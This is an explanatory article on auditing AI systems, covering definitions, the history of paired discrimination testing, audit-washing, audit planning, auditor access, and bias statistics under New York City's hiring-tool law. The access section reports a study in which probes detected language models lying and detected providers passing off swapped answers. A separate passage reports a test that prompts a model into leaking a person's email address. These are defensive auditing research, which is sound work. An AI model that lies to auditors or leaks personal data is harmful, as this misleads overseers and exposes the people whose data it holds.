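# Auditing, Reviewing and Assessing AI Systems: Methods, and the Rules in the United States, the European Union, Canada and the United Kingdom

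## What AI assessments, reviews and audits are

An AI audit is an independent examination of an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria, with the findings reported. Employers, banks, hospitals and public agencies use AI systems to help decide who gets an interview, a loan, a treatment or a benefit. An audit can help show whether such a system works as its maker claims and treats people fairly. Assessments and reviews are related to audits but usually less independent or less strict. Some organisations commission audits voluntarily, and others are legally required to. New York City, for example, requires independent audits of automated hiring tools. The field is young, and practitioners still disagree about what counts as an audit.

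### Models, systems and scores

An employer that receives more applications than its recruiters can read might buy a tool to rank the applicants. The tool's core is a model. *Glossary of Terms* (2024), published by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US federal agency that advises on communications policy, defines a model as the component of an AI system that uses computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to turn inputs into outputs. The larger system in this example consists of the form that collects the résumés, the model, and the screen on which recruiters see the ranking. The company that develops the tool or puts it on the market is the provider, and the employer that uses it is the deployer. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can do many tasks, and companies build the same model into many products.

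Developers make a model by fitting it to training data, which consists of past examples. For the ranking tool, these might be old résumés and a record of whom the firm hired. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* points out that old data can determine what a model treats as a "desirable employee". If past managers favoured one group, the model may well favour it too.

The finished model gives each applicant a score, say from 0 to 100. A decision threshold is the score that triggers an action. If the threshold is 70, for example, only applicants who score above 70 go through to a recruiter. A person chooses the threshold, and the choice can matter a great deal. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) recounts a dispute over Amazon's face recognition product, which wrongly matched 28 members of the US Congress to police mugshots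 in a test by the American Civil Liberties Union. Amazon objected that the testers had ignored the 99% confidence threshold it recommended for public safety uses. The testers replied that they had used 80% because it was the default setting, and so the one customers were likely to use. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy conclude that audits are most useful when they examine a system as people use it in practice.

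### What each exercise would produce

An assessment is any structured examination of a system's risks or effects, often by the organisation that builds or uses it. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) separates risk assessment, which covers risks such as bias, loss of privacy and damage to the organisation's reputation, from impact assessment, which covers anticipated wider effects on equality, human rights or the environment. For the ranking tool, the employer's personnel and legal staff might work through such questions before signing the contract, then list the risks and planned remedies in a document. Canada's federal government similarly uses a questionnaire to grade its automated systems.

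A review is a critical examination of a system by people who did not build it, whether or not they work for the same organisation. It ends in advice or a decision. For example, a statistician, an employment lawyer and an experienced recruiter might read the employer's assessment alongside the provider's test results. They might conclude that the employer should buy the tool only if a recruiter also reads a sample of the applications that fall below the threshold.

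An audit of the same tool would start with an identified version of it and with criteria, the rules, standards or thresholds against which the auditor judges the evidence. Suppose 400 men and 300 women applied, and 120 men and 60 women scored above the tool's threshold. The selection rate, the share of a group that gets the favourable outcome, is 30% for men and 20% for women. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, so for women it is 20 ÷ 30, or about 0.67. If the criterion is a ratio of at least 0.8 (the "four-fifths rule", a benchmark for hiring tools), the auditor reports that the tool fell short, but working out how to repair it is a separate job.

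Assurance is evidence that gives other people justified confidence in a claim about a system, and an audit is one way to produce it. A conformity assessment shows that a product or system meets specified requirements. Either the maker or an outside body can do the checking. The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment for "high-risk" systems, the category with the heaviest duties short of a ban.

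### Accountants and house-hunters

The word "audit" came to AI by two routes, one of which was accounting. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) dates modern financial auditing to 1844, when the British Parliament passed the Joint Stock Companies Act, which required directors to issue audited financial statements to investors. Shareholders needed a check on the professional managers who ran their companies, and professional bodies soon formed to certify auditors. The accounting scholar Michael Power later called this kind of audit a "ritual of verification" whose main function is to produce comfort.

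The other route is research on racial discrimination. Vecchione and her co-authors describe how US civic groups in the 1940s and 1950s worked with researchers to document discrimination that no statute yet prohibited, hoping the facts would persuade people to change their behaviour. The best-known method from this tradition is the paired test. Two people, one white and one from a minority, pose as equally qualified home-seekers, ask about the same housing, and separately write down how the agent treated them. Since the two match on paper in everything but race, a consistent gap in treatment is evidence of discrimination. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) took the method nationwide in 1977. HUD's *Measuring Racial Discrimination in American Housing Markets* (1979) reports on matched pairs drawn from 300 Black and 300 white testers, who answered newspaper advertisements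 in 40 metropolitan areas.

Later researchers sent out fictitious résumés instead of testers. In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements, sending each employer four such résumés. Those with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback than similar ones with Black-sounding names. The design is inexpensive and well controlled, but it covers only a small part of hiring. Vecchione and her co-authors cite an analysis of more than 100 such studies, of which only 13 followed applicants to a job offer. The analysis found substantial further discrimination after the callback. An audit of the ranking tool alone would also miss any discrimination in interviews.

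Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed using the method on internet platforms. They modeled their approach on the housing tests and expressly distinguished it from financial auditing. They also noted that an audit of an algorithm usually targets one named company, whereas the housing studies estimated how common discrimination was across many landlords, none of whom mattered much individually.

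### Rival definitions

Much of the disagreement over the word "audit" comes from these two origins. ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes audit rules for AI, favors the meaning used in accounting. Its statement of terms, *Taxonomy* (Carrier and Brown, 2021), reserves "audit" for work by certified practitioners who apply a third party's rules and judge compliance with each as either "compliant" or "non-compliant". The auditor may take no money from the client beyond the audit fee, is legally liable for false statements, and writes a report for the public. Carrier and Brown say that, by this standard, most services that examine AI are assessments or consultations at best. ForHumanity also trains and certifies auditors, so it has a stake in a strict definition.

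*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit far more permissively, as any independent assessment of an identified target against articulated expectations for the sake of accountability. "Independent" means operationally separate from the team that engineered the system, so colleagues in another department can qualify. "Identified" rules out studies of hypothetical models that nobody uses. The expectations may be as precise as the four-fifths rule or as vague as a list of ethical principles.

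NTIA's position is between the two. Its glossary defines an audit as an evaluation of performance, process, or both against transparent criteria, and it reserves the word for independent evaluations. Yet the same entry allows an entity to audit its own systems. These statements are consistent only if a company's own staff can count as independent, as Birhane and colleagues hold.

In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial systems for classifying faces by gender were much more accurate for lighter-skinned men than for darker-skinned women. They had no contract with the companies and no official rules to apply. Their study counts as an audit under Birhane and colleagues' definition but not under Carrier and Brown's. A strict definition therefore excludes some of the work that made algorithm auditing famous, while a loose one includes internal memos that no outsider sees.

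Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, describe audits as checks on outcomes, mostly done after deployment and mostly aimed at finding faults. They use "assurance" to cover both process and outcomes throughout a system's life. Their definition of an audit contradicts NTIA's, which includes process. In a survey of 1,347 business leaders and managers for the UK government, only half said that "audit", "assessment" and "assurance" mean different things (Houghton and King, 2024, *AI Assurance Taxonomies*).

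### What to ask about any audit

Because the label reveals so little, it helps to place an audit on four separate scales. One is the auditor's relation to the organisation. Usually, a first-party audit is one an organisation carries out on itself, a second-party audit is done by a customer or business partner, and a third-party audit is done by an independent outsider. But sources disagree about how to classify a firm that the employer hires to audit its ranking tool. Kim and colleagues would call the firm a third party, because its staff are outside the team that builds and runs the system. NTIA uses the term "contracted second party". Birhane and colleagues class the firm as an internal auditor, because it has a contract with the organisation it audits. The AI Now Institute, a research group, likewise reserves "third-party audit" for work by journalists, researchers and others with no such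 contract. Readers therefore can't tell from the term "third-party audit" alone who paid for the audit. Outsiders with no contract can speak freely, but they often get a lower access level, meaning that they may see less of the system and do less with it.

Assessments also differ in timing. The *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, a guide from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), calls a study of likely effects before launch an impact assessment, and the same kind of study after launch an impact evaluation. The employer can run the tool on last year's applications before launch and still decide not to buy it, but nobody can see whether recruiters look past the first page of the ranking until the tool is in use.

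Audits also differ in what they examine. Mökander distinguishes technology-oriented audits, which examine a system's outputs for different inputs, from process-oriented audits, which examine how its provider manages quality. A technology-oriented audit of the ranking tool would compare selection rates, while a process-oriented audit would check who approved the training data and whether anyone retests the tool after an update. Most people assume that good procedures make fair results more likely. Kim and colleagues, whose framework inspects both procedures and results, say they have not tried to prove a causal link.

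The last scale runs from open exploration to checking against fixed criteria. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, divides it into four bands, from "exploratory" to "specific". Some red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find flaws, is at the exploratory end. People probing the ranking tool freely might discover that it marks down applicants who took years off to care for a relative, even if no criterion covered that fault. A specific test would only compute the impact ratio. In a talk, *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen put New York's hiring-tool audit at the specific end, as good for comparing organisations but poor at finding new forms of discrimination. CDEI's *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021), from a UK government advisory body, instead lists "bias audit" among open-ended methods that do not strictly require independence, so the term can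 describe nearly opposite exercises.

### Audit-washing

These disagreements matter outside the field because people rely on the results. A provider could advertise its ranking tool as "independently audited" because a consultant on its payroll once ran a single test, on data the provider chose, for a version it has since replaced. The provider might be able to defend each word, but an employer or a rejected applicant would take the phrase to mean much more.

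An inadequate audit gives false assurance that a company complies with norms or laws, and may even excuse the harm it was meant to catch. The German Marshall Fund calls this audit-washing, by analogy with greenwashing, and cites privacy assessments as one example. The US Federal Trade Commission often settles privacy cases by requiring the company to obtain an outside assessment, which measures the company against its own goals rather than a third party's standards. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although during the same period it lost several court rulings, some of which suggested that it had broken federal wiretapping law.

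Its longer case study, the civil rights audit that Facebook commissioned in 2018, fits the charge less well. The problem there seems to have been that a strong report lacked consequences, not that a weak check was passed off as a strong one. The auditors were independent enough to write in their final report of 2020 that some of the company's decisions were "significant setbacks for civil rights". But the audit had no standard fixed in advance and created no duty to act, and Facebook announced that it would not make every change the auditors wanted.

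Bogen recommends that auditors publish their methods, their assumptions and the version of the system they examined, and decide before the test what result would count as a concern. Carrier and Brown put more weight on liability. They cite Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed over its work for Enron and WorldCom, as proof that false assurance can have serious consequences for auditors. But the example also shows the limits of professional standards, since Andersen's auditors were certified and worked under public rules, yet still signed the accounts.

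## Planning an audit: scope, criteria, independence and access

Before testing anything, an auditor has to settle which system to examine, whom it affects, which risks matter most, what result would count as a failure, and how much of the system the auditor may see. The auditor records the answers in a written test plan. Mistakes at this stage are hard to repair because a well-executed test looks sound even when it tests the wrong thing.

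### Drawing the boundary

The narrowest audit of the ranking tool covers only the model. A wider one covers the product, including the application form, the threshold and any settings the employer can change. The widest also covers the recruiters who read the ranking and decide whom to call.

The choice of scope can change an audit's findings. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, describe a hiring tool that splits candidates into pages, which makes recruiters much more likely to contact those on the first page. A place on that page is arguably the favourable outcome, so the auditor should compare how often men and women get one. An auditor who looked only at the model would compare scores and might find nothing wrong. Auditors often leave out how people use a system's output, partly because of access. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher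 (2025), in *Access Denied*, observe that most audits cover the algorithm alone because such audits need less privileged access and companies find them less invasive.

An audit's scope should also include the system's settings. Amazon and the testers of its face recognition product disagreed about a default threshold. Lam and colleagues propose that a company list every setting a user can change, identify the ones that affect who gets selected, justify the defaults, and disclose the combination it used in the test.

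### Ranking the risks

Next, the auditor lists the people involved. Kim and colleagues use six roles: the leaders who set an organisation's goals, the designers who turn those goals into a technical problem, the developers, the deployers who fit the system into daily work, the end-users, and the people the system affects. The ranking tool's end-users are recruiters. The people it affects include applicants who scored below the threshold, and the auditor has to seek them out because no recruiter will ever meet them.

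Auditors cannot test everything, so they need a way to set priorities. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) borrows one from safety engineering, called failure modes and effects analysis. A team lists the foreseeable ways a system could fail and uses their likelihood and severity to decide what to test first. The paper applies the method to two invented products. A seemingly harmless photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile may exclude autistic people and people whose culture has other norms about smiling. A tool that screens families for child abuse could do more serious harm, because a false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could leave a child injured or dead. Raji and colleagues think a company might reasonably cancel that project.

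They also acknowledge that risk lists can miss a technology's largest effects, as critics say happened before the 2008 financial crisis, so they add open-ended "what if" questions. For the ranking tool, one question might be what happens to a rejected applicant if every large employer in town buys the same product.

### Turning rules into criteria

Laws and company policies are seldom written in a form that anyone can test. Lam and colleagues define criteria as observable conditions on which auditors can reach an unambiguous opinion from evidence they can obtain. They apply this definition to New York City's hiring law, which requires auditors to calculate impact ratios. To calculate these, the auditor needs to know what counts as selection, which could be a score above the threshold, an interview or a job. Lam and colleagues require the company to choose one and justify it. They also require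 a test of statistical significance and specify which test to use for small samples.

The audit criteria go further than the law by also covering governance and risk assessment. For example, someone at the company must be accountable for bias and have real influence over changes to the product. The reason given for these additions is that an auditor can't judge whether a calculation is reliable without knowing how the company made the decisions behind it. An employer could fairly object that the city never asked for them.

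*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) shows how a requirement can be turned into a test and then a grade, using the rule, found in seven legal and voluntary frameworks, that a system should not leak personal data. The test puts a person's email address into a conversation and measures how often the model later reveals it. In published benchmark results, an early version of GPT-4 revealed the address in 0% of trials with no encouragement, 51% after seeing one example of such a leak, and 84% after seeing three. On the taxonomy's scale, any rate of 60% or more gets the highest severity score, and the worst result sets the grade, so the model gets an E.

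The same three results average 45%. An auditor who picked the rule after seeing them could truthfully report 0%, 45% or 84%, so auditors have to set the criteria before they see the results. Criteria set early can still be wrong. Galdon Clavell and colleagues call their thresholds a first calibration. Their firm, Eticas, sells audits and keeps most of its other thresholds private.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, suggest treating an audit as a hypothesis test, much like a trial. The auditor presumes, for example, that the tool treats men and women equally, and rejects that presumption only if the evidence passes a threshold set in advance. The threshold determines how often the auditor will wrongly conclude that a fair tool discriminates. If the auditor instead presumes that the tool discriminates, the burden of proof shifts to the provider, who has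 to show that it doesn't.

### Procedures for insiders and outsiders

Raji and colleagues wrote their procedure for a company's own staff, who examine a product before launch. It has five stages:

- **Scoping.** The auditors review the product's purpose, its likely social effects and the principles the company says it follows. They barely touch the system itself.
- **Mapping.** They record who built what, interview those people, and begin the failure analysis.
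- **Collecting artefacts.** They check that the documents exist, including a "model card" on the model's intended uses and its performance for different groups, and a "datasheet" on where the data came from.
- **Testing.** They feed the system inputs designed to trigger the failures they ranked highest, and chart the risks.
- **Reflection.** They compare the results with the company's principles, agree a repair plan with the engineers, and file a summary report with the full record of decisions.

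This suits an organisation that can still change or drop the product. Insiders can also see training data and early versions that outsiders rarely get. The third stage is often harder than it sounds. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) report in *Can AI be Auditable?* that developers tend to treat documentation as slow and optional. Raji and colleagues allow auditors to write missing documents themselves, which helps the product but leaves the auditors checking their own work. They also admit that internal auditors share the company's interests. Companies rarely publish the results, which Verma and colleagues give as one reason outsiders don't find internal audits credible.

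Lam and colleagues' "criterion audit" is for people outside the company who need to know whether a system meets a particular law or standard. The auditor learns how the system works through a questionnaire or interviews, and the company submits documents as evidence on each criterion. The auditor then verifies this evidence, for instance by watching staff repeat a calculation, and publishes a report on whether the system met each criterion. A certificate records whether the system passed overall. The auditor counts as independent if it has no contract with the company or, when the company pays for the audit, if strict safeguards against conflicts of interest apply.

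An outside auditor can run the tests or examine tests that the company ran. Lam and colleagues prefer the second approach because it is cheaper at scale and because people who run a test are badly placed to judge it impartially. They concede that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping. All of them work for a company that sells these audits. They acknowledge that little prevents a client from "opinion shopping", or looking for the most lenient auditor, so a firm that sets itself strict independence rules risks losing business.

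Kim and colleagues published a prototype in June 2026 designed to combine an insider's view of process with an outsider's judgement. It consists of a chart of who is responsible for what, interview questions for each role, a rubric that rates both process and outcomes from "lagging" to "industry-leading", and a report template. They piloted it on two systems. They interviewed four employees of a large private firm about a tool for tagging business documents, which the firm had already shut down, and seven people about a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, which was still in testing. Six specialists in auditing and governance also gave their opinions after a ten-minute presentation.

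The interviews revealed faults that testing the outputs would probably have missed. The firm had built the tagging tool partly because its leaders wanted to be seen doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was feasible. Nobody had properly consulted the intended users. Kim and colleagues conclude that assurance may be most valuable before anyone builds the system. But they did not collect data, performance records or documentation in either pilot, so the half of the framework that rates outcomes remains untested. They also ran the pilots themselves. One housing worker had trouble with the questions and doubted that people seeking housing would understand them at all.

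### What each level of access can show

With query access, often called black-box access, an auditor can submit invented résumés and record the scores to see whether a different name or a career gap lowers them. Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least query access, because the evidence clearly comes from the system itself, the provider can keep its code secret, and the same test still works after an update. But queries can't show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and invented résumés can't show how the tool treated real applicants.

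For that, the auditor needs data and documents that explain it. *The argument for holistic AI audits*, an opinion piece on the OECD's AI website, describes an employer whose algorithm gives unequal results. The employer then adjusts the scores by group until they look balanced. An audit of outcomes would find nothing wrong, although the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids the adjustment. Records of how the company produced the scores could reveal the adjustment.

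The quality of the data matters as much as permission to see it. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other healthcare coverage. The auditor had summary statistics, individual records with the model's outputs, or individual records without them. Removing information from the individual records or anonymising them could sharply raise the audit's error rates, even though the task, comparing results between groups, was among the simplest in the field. A provider could therefore appear open by handing over a large file that still leaves the auditor unable to detect a real disparity.

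Access to the model's internals (white-box access) lets an auditor inspect the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and even retrain it. This can help explain a suspicious result, for example by showing whether the ranking model uses postcode as a stand-in for race, but it does not show what recruiters do with the ranking.

### How much access is worth

Providers resist giving deep access, so it helps to know what an auditor gains from it. Goyal, Cen and Ho measured this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026). They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do the auditor's job, and varied each probe's size, its access to the audited model, and the number of queries or transcripts it had. The probes estimated the gap between two groups' average results, detected whether a company had passed off the model's answer to one input as its answer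 to another, and detected lies by language models.

They scored the first task by the average error in the estimated gap and the other two by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a random bad case a higher suspicion score than a random honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect detection.

| Task | Models audited | Effect of more access | Effect of more data | Effect of a larger probe |
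|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | Error falls by 0.01–0.03 | Error falls by 0.04–0.10 with larger probes | Error falls by 0.02–0.10 |
| Detecting swapped answers | 1,500 small classifiers | AUROC rises by about 0.19 in all | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Little, beyond the smallest probes |
| Detecting lies | 4 large language models | AUROC rises by 0.13 with one internal layer, then by 0.01 or less per layer | AUROC rises by 0.17 without internal layers, 0.06 with them | AUROC rises by at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts |

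The fairness result makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, and access to the model's internals adds little to measuring it. An employer negotiating a bias audit of the ranking tool should probably ask for more applicant records before asking for the weights. The swapped answers are more worrying, because probes given only the model's final decisions did no better than guessing, however much data they had. An auditor with such limited access may be unable to tell whether the provider is returning the tool's real answers.

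More of one resource can sometimes make up for less of another. In lie detection, 3,000 transcripts with no internal access gave an AUROC of 0.90, close to the 0.92 from 100 transcripts with access to one internal layer. 3,000 transcripts and one layer together gave 0.98. But when probes with full access and the most data were tested on kinds of lies they had not been trained on, their average fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The classifiers also had only five inputs each, and Goyal and colleagues knew the right answers in advance, which real auditors don't. Their figures are more useful for deciding what access and data to negotiate for than as a standard for any particular audit.

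### When the provider refuses

Sometimes an auditor cannot negotiate access. *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (2023) points out that researchers can often collect data from online platforms without the company's help, but that in many other fields the company controls all access. Platforms can still stop an audit. Zaccour and colleagues cite the research group AlgorithmWatch, which abandoned its study of Instagram's algorithms under pressure from Meta. Voluntary cooperation may also be rare. One of the specialists Kim and colleagues interviewed could not "fathom any organization" they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance.

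An auditor who is refused access should report it. The lowest of Kim and colleagues' four overall grades is "inadequate access to perform the evaluation", which resembles the disclaimer a financial auditor issues when unable to give an opinion. The employer can still calculate selection rates from its own applicants' records without the provider's cooperation, though it may never find out what caused any gap between them. It is most likely to get more access by negotiating before it signs the contract, while the provider still wants the sale.

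### Writing the test plan

The test plan records the decisions so far, including the version and settings of the tool, the groups to compare, the favourable outcome and the criterion. It should also include the source of the data, because a provider that supplies the data can choose applicants on whom the tool does well. For audits under the New York law, Lam and colleagues accept specially collected test data only if the company shows that it has too few records of real use for a meaningful analysis and explains how it collected the test data. If real records exist, the auditor should draw the sample or at least watch someone extract it.

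The plan also needs a sample size. Suppose the tool really selects 30% of men and 24% of women, an impact ratio of 0.8. The auditor accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference when none exists, and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting this one. The standard formula for two equal groups multiplies the sum of their variances by a constant that reflects those two choices, and divides by the square of the gap:

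n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.24 × 0.76) ÷ (0.30 − 0.24)² ≈ 856

A common variant gives 859, so the auditor needs about 860 men and 860 women. With only 400 men and 300 women, as in the earlier example, the chance of detecting this gap would be about 43%, so a finding of "no significant difference" would be weak evidence that there is no gap. Smaller gaps require much larger samples. Telling 30% from 27% takes about 3,550 people per group. If the less-selected group made up only 5% of applicants, detecting the original gap would take about 420 of its members, or roughly 8,400 applicants in all.

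This calculation is for detecting any difference between the groups, not for showing that the ratio is below 0.8. If the true ratio is exactly 0.8, about half of all samples will give a ratio below 0.8, however large the samples are. The auditor therefore has to specify in the plan which of the two claims to test.

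## Testing a model for bias

A bias test compares how a system treats different groups of people. The auditor chooses the groups and an outcome, calculates how often each group gets that outcome, checks whether chance could explain any difference, and looks for its cause. If the provider then changes the system, the auditor tests it again. The arithmetic can be done in a spreadsheet, but small groups, missing records and conflicting definitions of fairness are harder to deal with.

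### The four-fifths rule and New York's variant

For the ranking tool, the groups might be men and women, and the favourable outcome might be a score above the threshold. The impact ratio is the lower selection rate divided by the higher. The usual benchmark is the four-fifths rule, from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (EEOC, 1978). Under this rule, federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring method disproportionately excludes a group.

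Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer's actions discouraged a group from applying. A larger gap may not count if it comes from small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting brought in an unusual pool of applicants. The 0.8 figure was therefore never a definition of discrimination, and its official standing is now in doubt. In a June opinion, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of federal employment law. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would rescind the agency's interpretive parts of the guidelines. New York City still requires auditors to compute the ratio, although it sets no pass mark.

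The ratio can hide a large gap when a tool advances almost everyone. If 95% of men and 80% of women score above the threshold, the ratio is 0.84, which is above the benchmark, yet the tool rejects women at four times the rate of men. An auditor should look at both selection rates and rejection rates.

Some tools only output a score, and the employer chooses the cutoff later. For these, New York City replaces the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives the example of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". In the example, 54.3% of the 92 men and 44.7% of the 76 women score above the median, so the impact ratio for women is 0.82.

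But few employers interview half of their applicants. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The employer interviews the top 150, of whom 100 are men and 50 are women. The ratio of scoring rates is 1.0, but the ratio of interview rates is 0.5. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find under the New York law, 116 in all, and criticised this mismatch between the metrics and the way employers use the tools in *Auditing the Audits*. If the employer has a threshold, the auditor should compute rates at that threshold and at a few others nearby, in case a small change makes a large difference.

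### When the ratio and the test disagree

A gap in selection rates might be a fluke. To check, the auditor calculates how large the gap is compared with the gaps that chance alone would usually produce. For two groups, the standard statistic is

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for everyone together. If the true rates are equal, z will be beyond ±1.96 only about 5% of the time, so auditors commonly call such a result statistically significant.

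If the ranking tool advances 120 of 400 men and 69 of 300 women, the rates are 30% and 23%, and the overall rate is 189 ÷ 700, or 27%. The denominator of the formula is 0.034, so z is 0.07 ÷ 0.034, or about 2.1. The table compares this case with a much smaller pool and a much larger one. The interval after each ratio is a 95% confidence interval, the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well.

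| Men advanced | Women advanced | Selection rates | Impact ratio | 95% interval | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 of 400 | 69 of 300 | 30% and 23% | 0.77 | 0.59 to 0.99 | 2.1 |
| 12 of 40 | 7 of 30 | 30% and 23% | 0.78 | 0.35 to 1.74 | 0.6 |
| 1,200 of 4,000 | 810 of 3,000 | 30% and 27% | 0.90 | 0.83 to 0.97 | 2.7 |

The pool of 700 fails on both measures. The pool of 70 has almost the same ratio, but a gap at least that large would appear about half the time even if the tool treated men and women identically. One more successful woman would have raised the ratio to 0.89. In the pool of 7,000 the ratio is well above 0.8, but chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

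The two measures disagree because the ratio measures only the size of the gap, while the z statistic also depends on the number of applicants. For the same rates, the z statistic grows with the square root of that number. A large enough employer will therefore find a significant difference in almost any tool, and no tool will show one if the employer is small enough.

The auditor should report the counts, both rates, the gap in percentage points, the ratio with its interval, and the result of the significance test. For the pool of 70, the report should say that the data are inconclusive. For the pool of 7,000, it should say that the tool probably favours men, by about three percentage points, and that the ratio meets the four-fifths benchmark. For the pool of 700, it should say that there is good evidence of a gap, because the ratio's interval excludes 1, but only weak evidence that the true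 ratio is below four-fifths, because the interval includes 0.8.

New York City leaves much of this to the auditor. Its rule lets employers use specially made test data when they have too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, but the city's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), says there is no specific requirement for statistical significance.

### Small and overlapping groups

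A tool can select men and women at the same rate, and Black and white applicants at the same rate, and still disadvantage a group defined by both sex and race. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, and the tool advances 30 white men, 20 white women, 20 Black men and 30 Black women. The selection rate is 25% for men, for women, for Black applicants and for white applicants. But white women and Black men advance at two-thirds the rate of white men and Black women. New York therefore requires separate ratios for each combination of sex and race or ethnicity.

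Splitting the applicants this way makes the groups smaller. In one of the sample tables in the city's rule, the ratio for women is 0.979 and no racial or ethnic group has a ratio below 0.84. But among the combined groups, the ratio for Native American women is 0.789, because the tool selected 7 of 17 applicants. If it had selected one more of them, the ratio would have been 0.90.

Dividing by the highest rate makes the problem worse, because the highest of many noisy rates is usually high partly by luck. If 14 groups of 20 applicants all had a true selection rate of 50%, chance alone would typically put the highest group's rate near 70% and the lowest near 30%, a ratio below 0.5. To reduce this problem, auditors can supplement the prescribed ratio by comparing each group with one large group they chose beforehand, or with everyone else combined.

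For very small groups, the z formula is unreliable. An exact test such as Fisher's, which works directly from the possible ways of dividing up the selected applicants, is safer, but it can't make up for a lack of data. The EEOC guidelines suggest gathering evidence over a longer period, or from other places that use the same method in similar circumstances.

New York also lets auditors leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as they explain why and publish the group's numbers. The 2% threshold is a poor test of whether a group is too small. In the "culture fit" example, groups of four people have to stay in, because four is 2.4% of 168 applicants. In a pool of 100,000, the auditor could leave out a group of 1,900, which is easily large enough to test. In the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined, auditors often used this rule to leave out the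 ratios for Pacific Islanders and Native Americans.

At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of those audits. None of these low ratios came from comparisons by sex alone. Racial bias may explain some of the difference, but comparisons by race also involve more and smaller groups, so noise probably explains some of it too. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, so auditors apparently calculate the ratio in different ways.

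### Applicants whose group nobody recorded

Many applicants decline to state their race or sex, and some employers never ask. In the New York collection, 83% of the audits reported missing demographic data for some applicants, and in several the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. Leaving these applicants out is harmless only if the tool treated them much like others of the same race or sex, which nobody can check without the missing data.

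An auditor can at least calculate how much the people with no recorded group could change the result. Gerchick and colleagues do this by assuming that all of them belong to one group. If that group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* people have no recorded group, then the group's selection rate must be between *s* ÷ (*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*a* + *x*). Suppose 50 people of unknown sex applied along with the 400 men and 300 women. The women's rate could be from 69 ÷ 350 to 119 ÷ 350, or about 20% to 34%. Dividing by the men's 30% gives a ratio between 0.66 and 1.13.

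The employer usually knows how many of the 50 advanced. If 14 did, the worst case for women is that those 14 were all men and the 36 rejected applicants were all women, which gives a ratio of 0.63. The best case is the reverse, which gives 0.96. The worst case is slightly lower than before because it also raises the men's rate, which the simpler method holds fixed.

Gerchick and colleagues found that if the missing applicants all belonged to one group, 70% of the ratios in the New York audits with usable figures could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

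Guessing each person's group from a first name, surname or postcode can hide bias, because random errors make groups look more alike than they are. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, the tool selects 30% of the men and 20% of the women, and three in four guesses are right. A quarter of the people labelled "women" are then men, and the reverse is true of those labelled "men", so the measured selection rates are 22.5% for women and 27.5% for men. The ratio between the rates appears to be 0.82 instead of 0.67, and the tool appears to meet the four-fifths benchmark.

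Non-random errors can push the result the other way. If a tool marks down applicants with distinctively Black names, and the auditor uses those same names to identify Black applicants, the auditor will count the people the tool treats worst and miss Black applicants with other names. The measured gap will then be larger than the gap for Black applicants as a whole.

Inference also works much better for some groups than others. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) had four language models guess the group of invented applicants whose names, affiliations and, for some groups, languages pointed to a particular background. The models identified the intended group at least 98.5% of the time for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic applicants, but only 48% of the time for Native American applicants and 8% for white applicants. In most of the misses, the models answered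 that the group could not be determined. Real résumés often contain fewer clues than the invented applicants were given.

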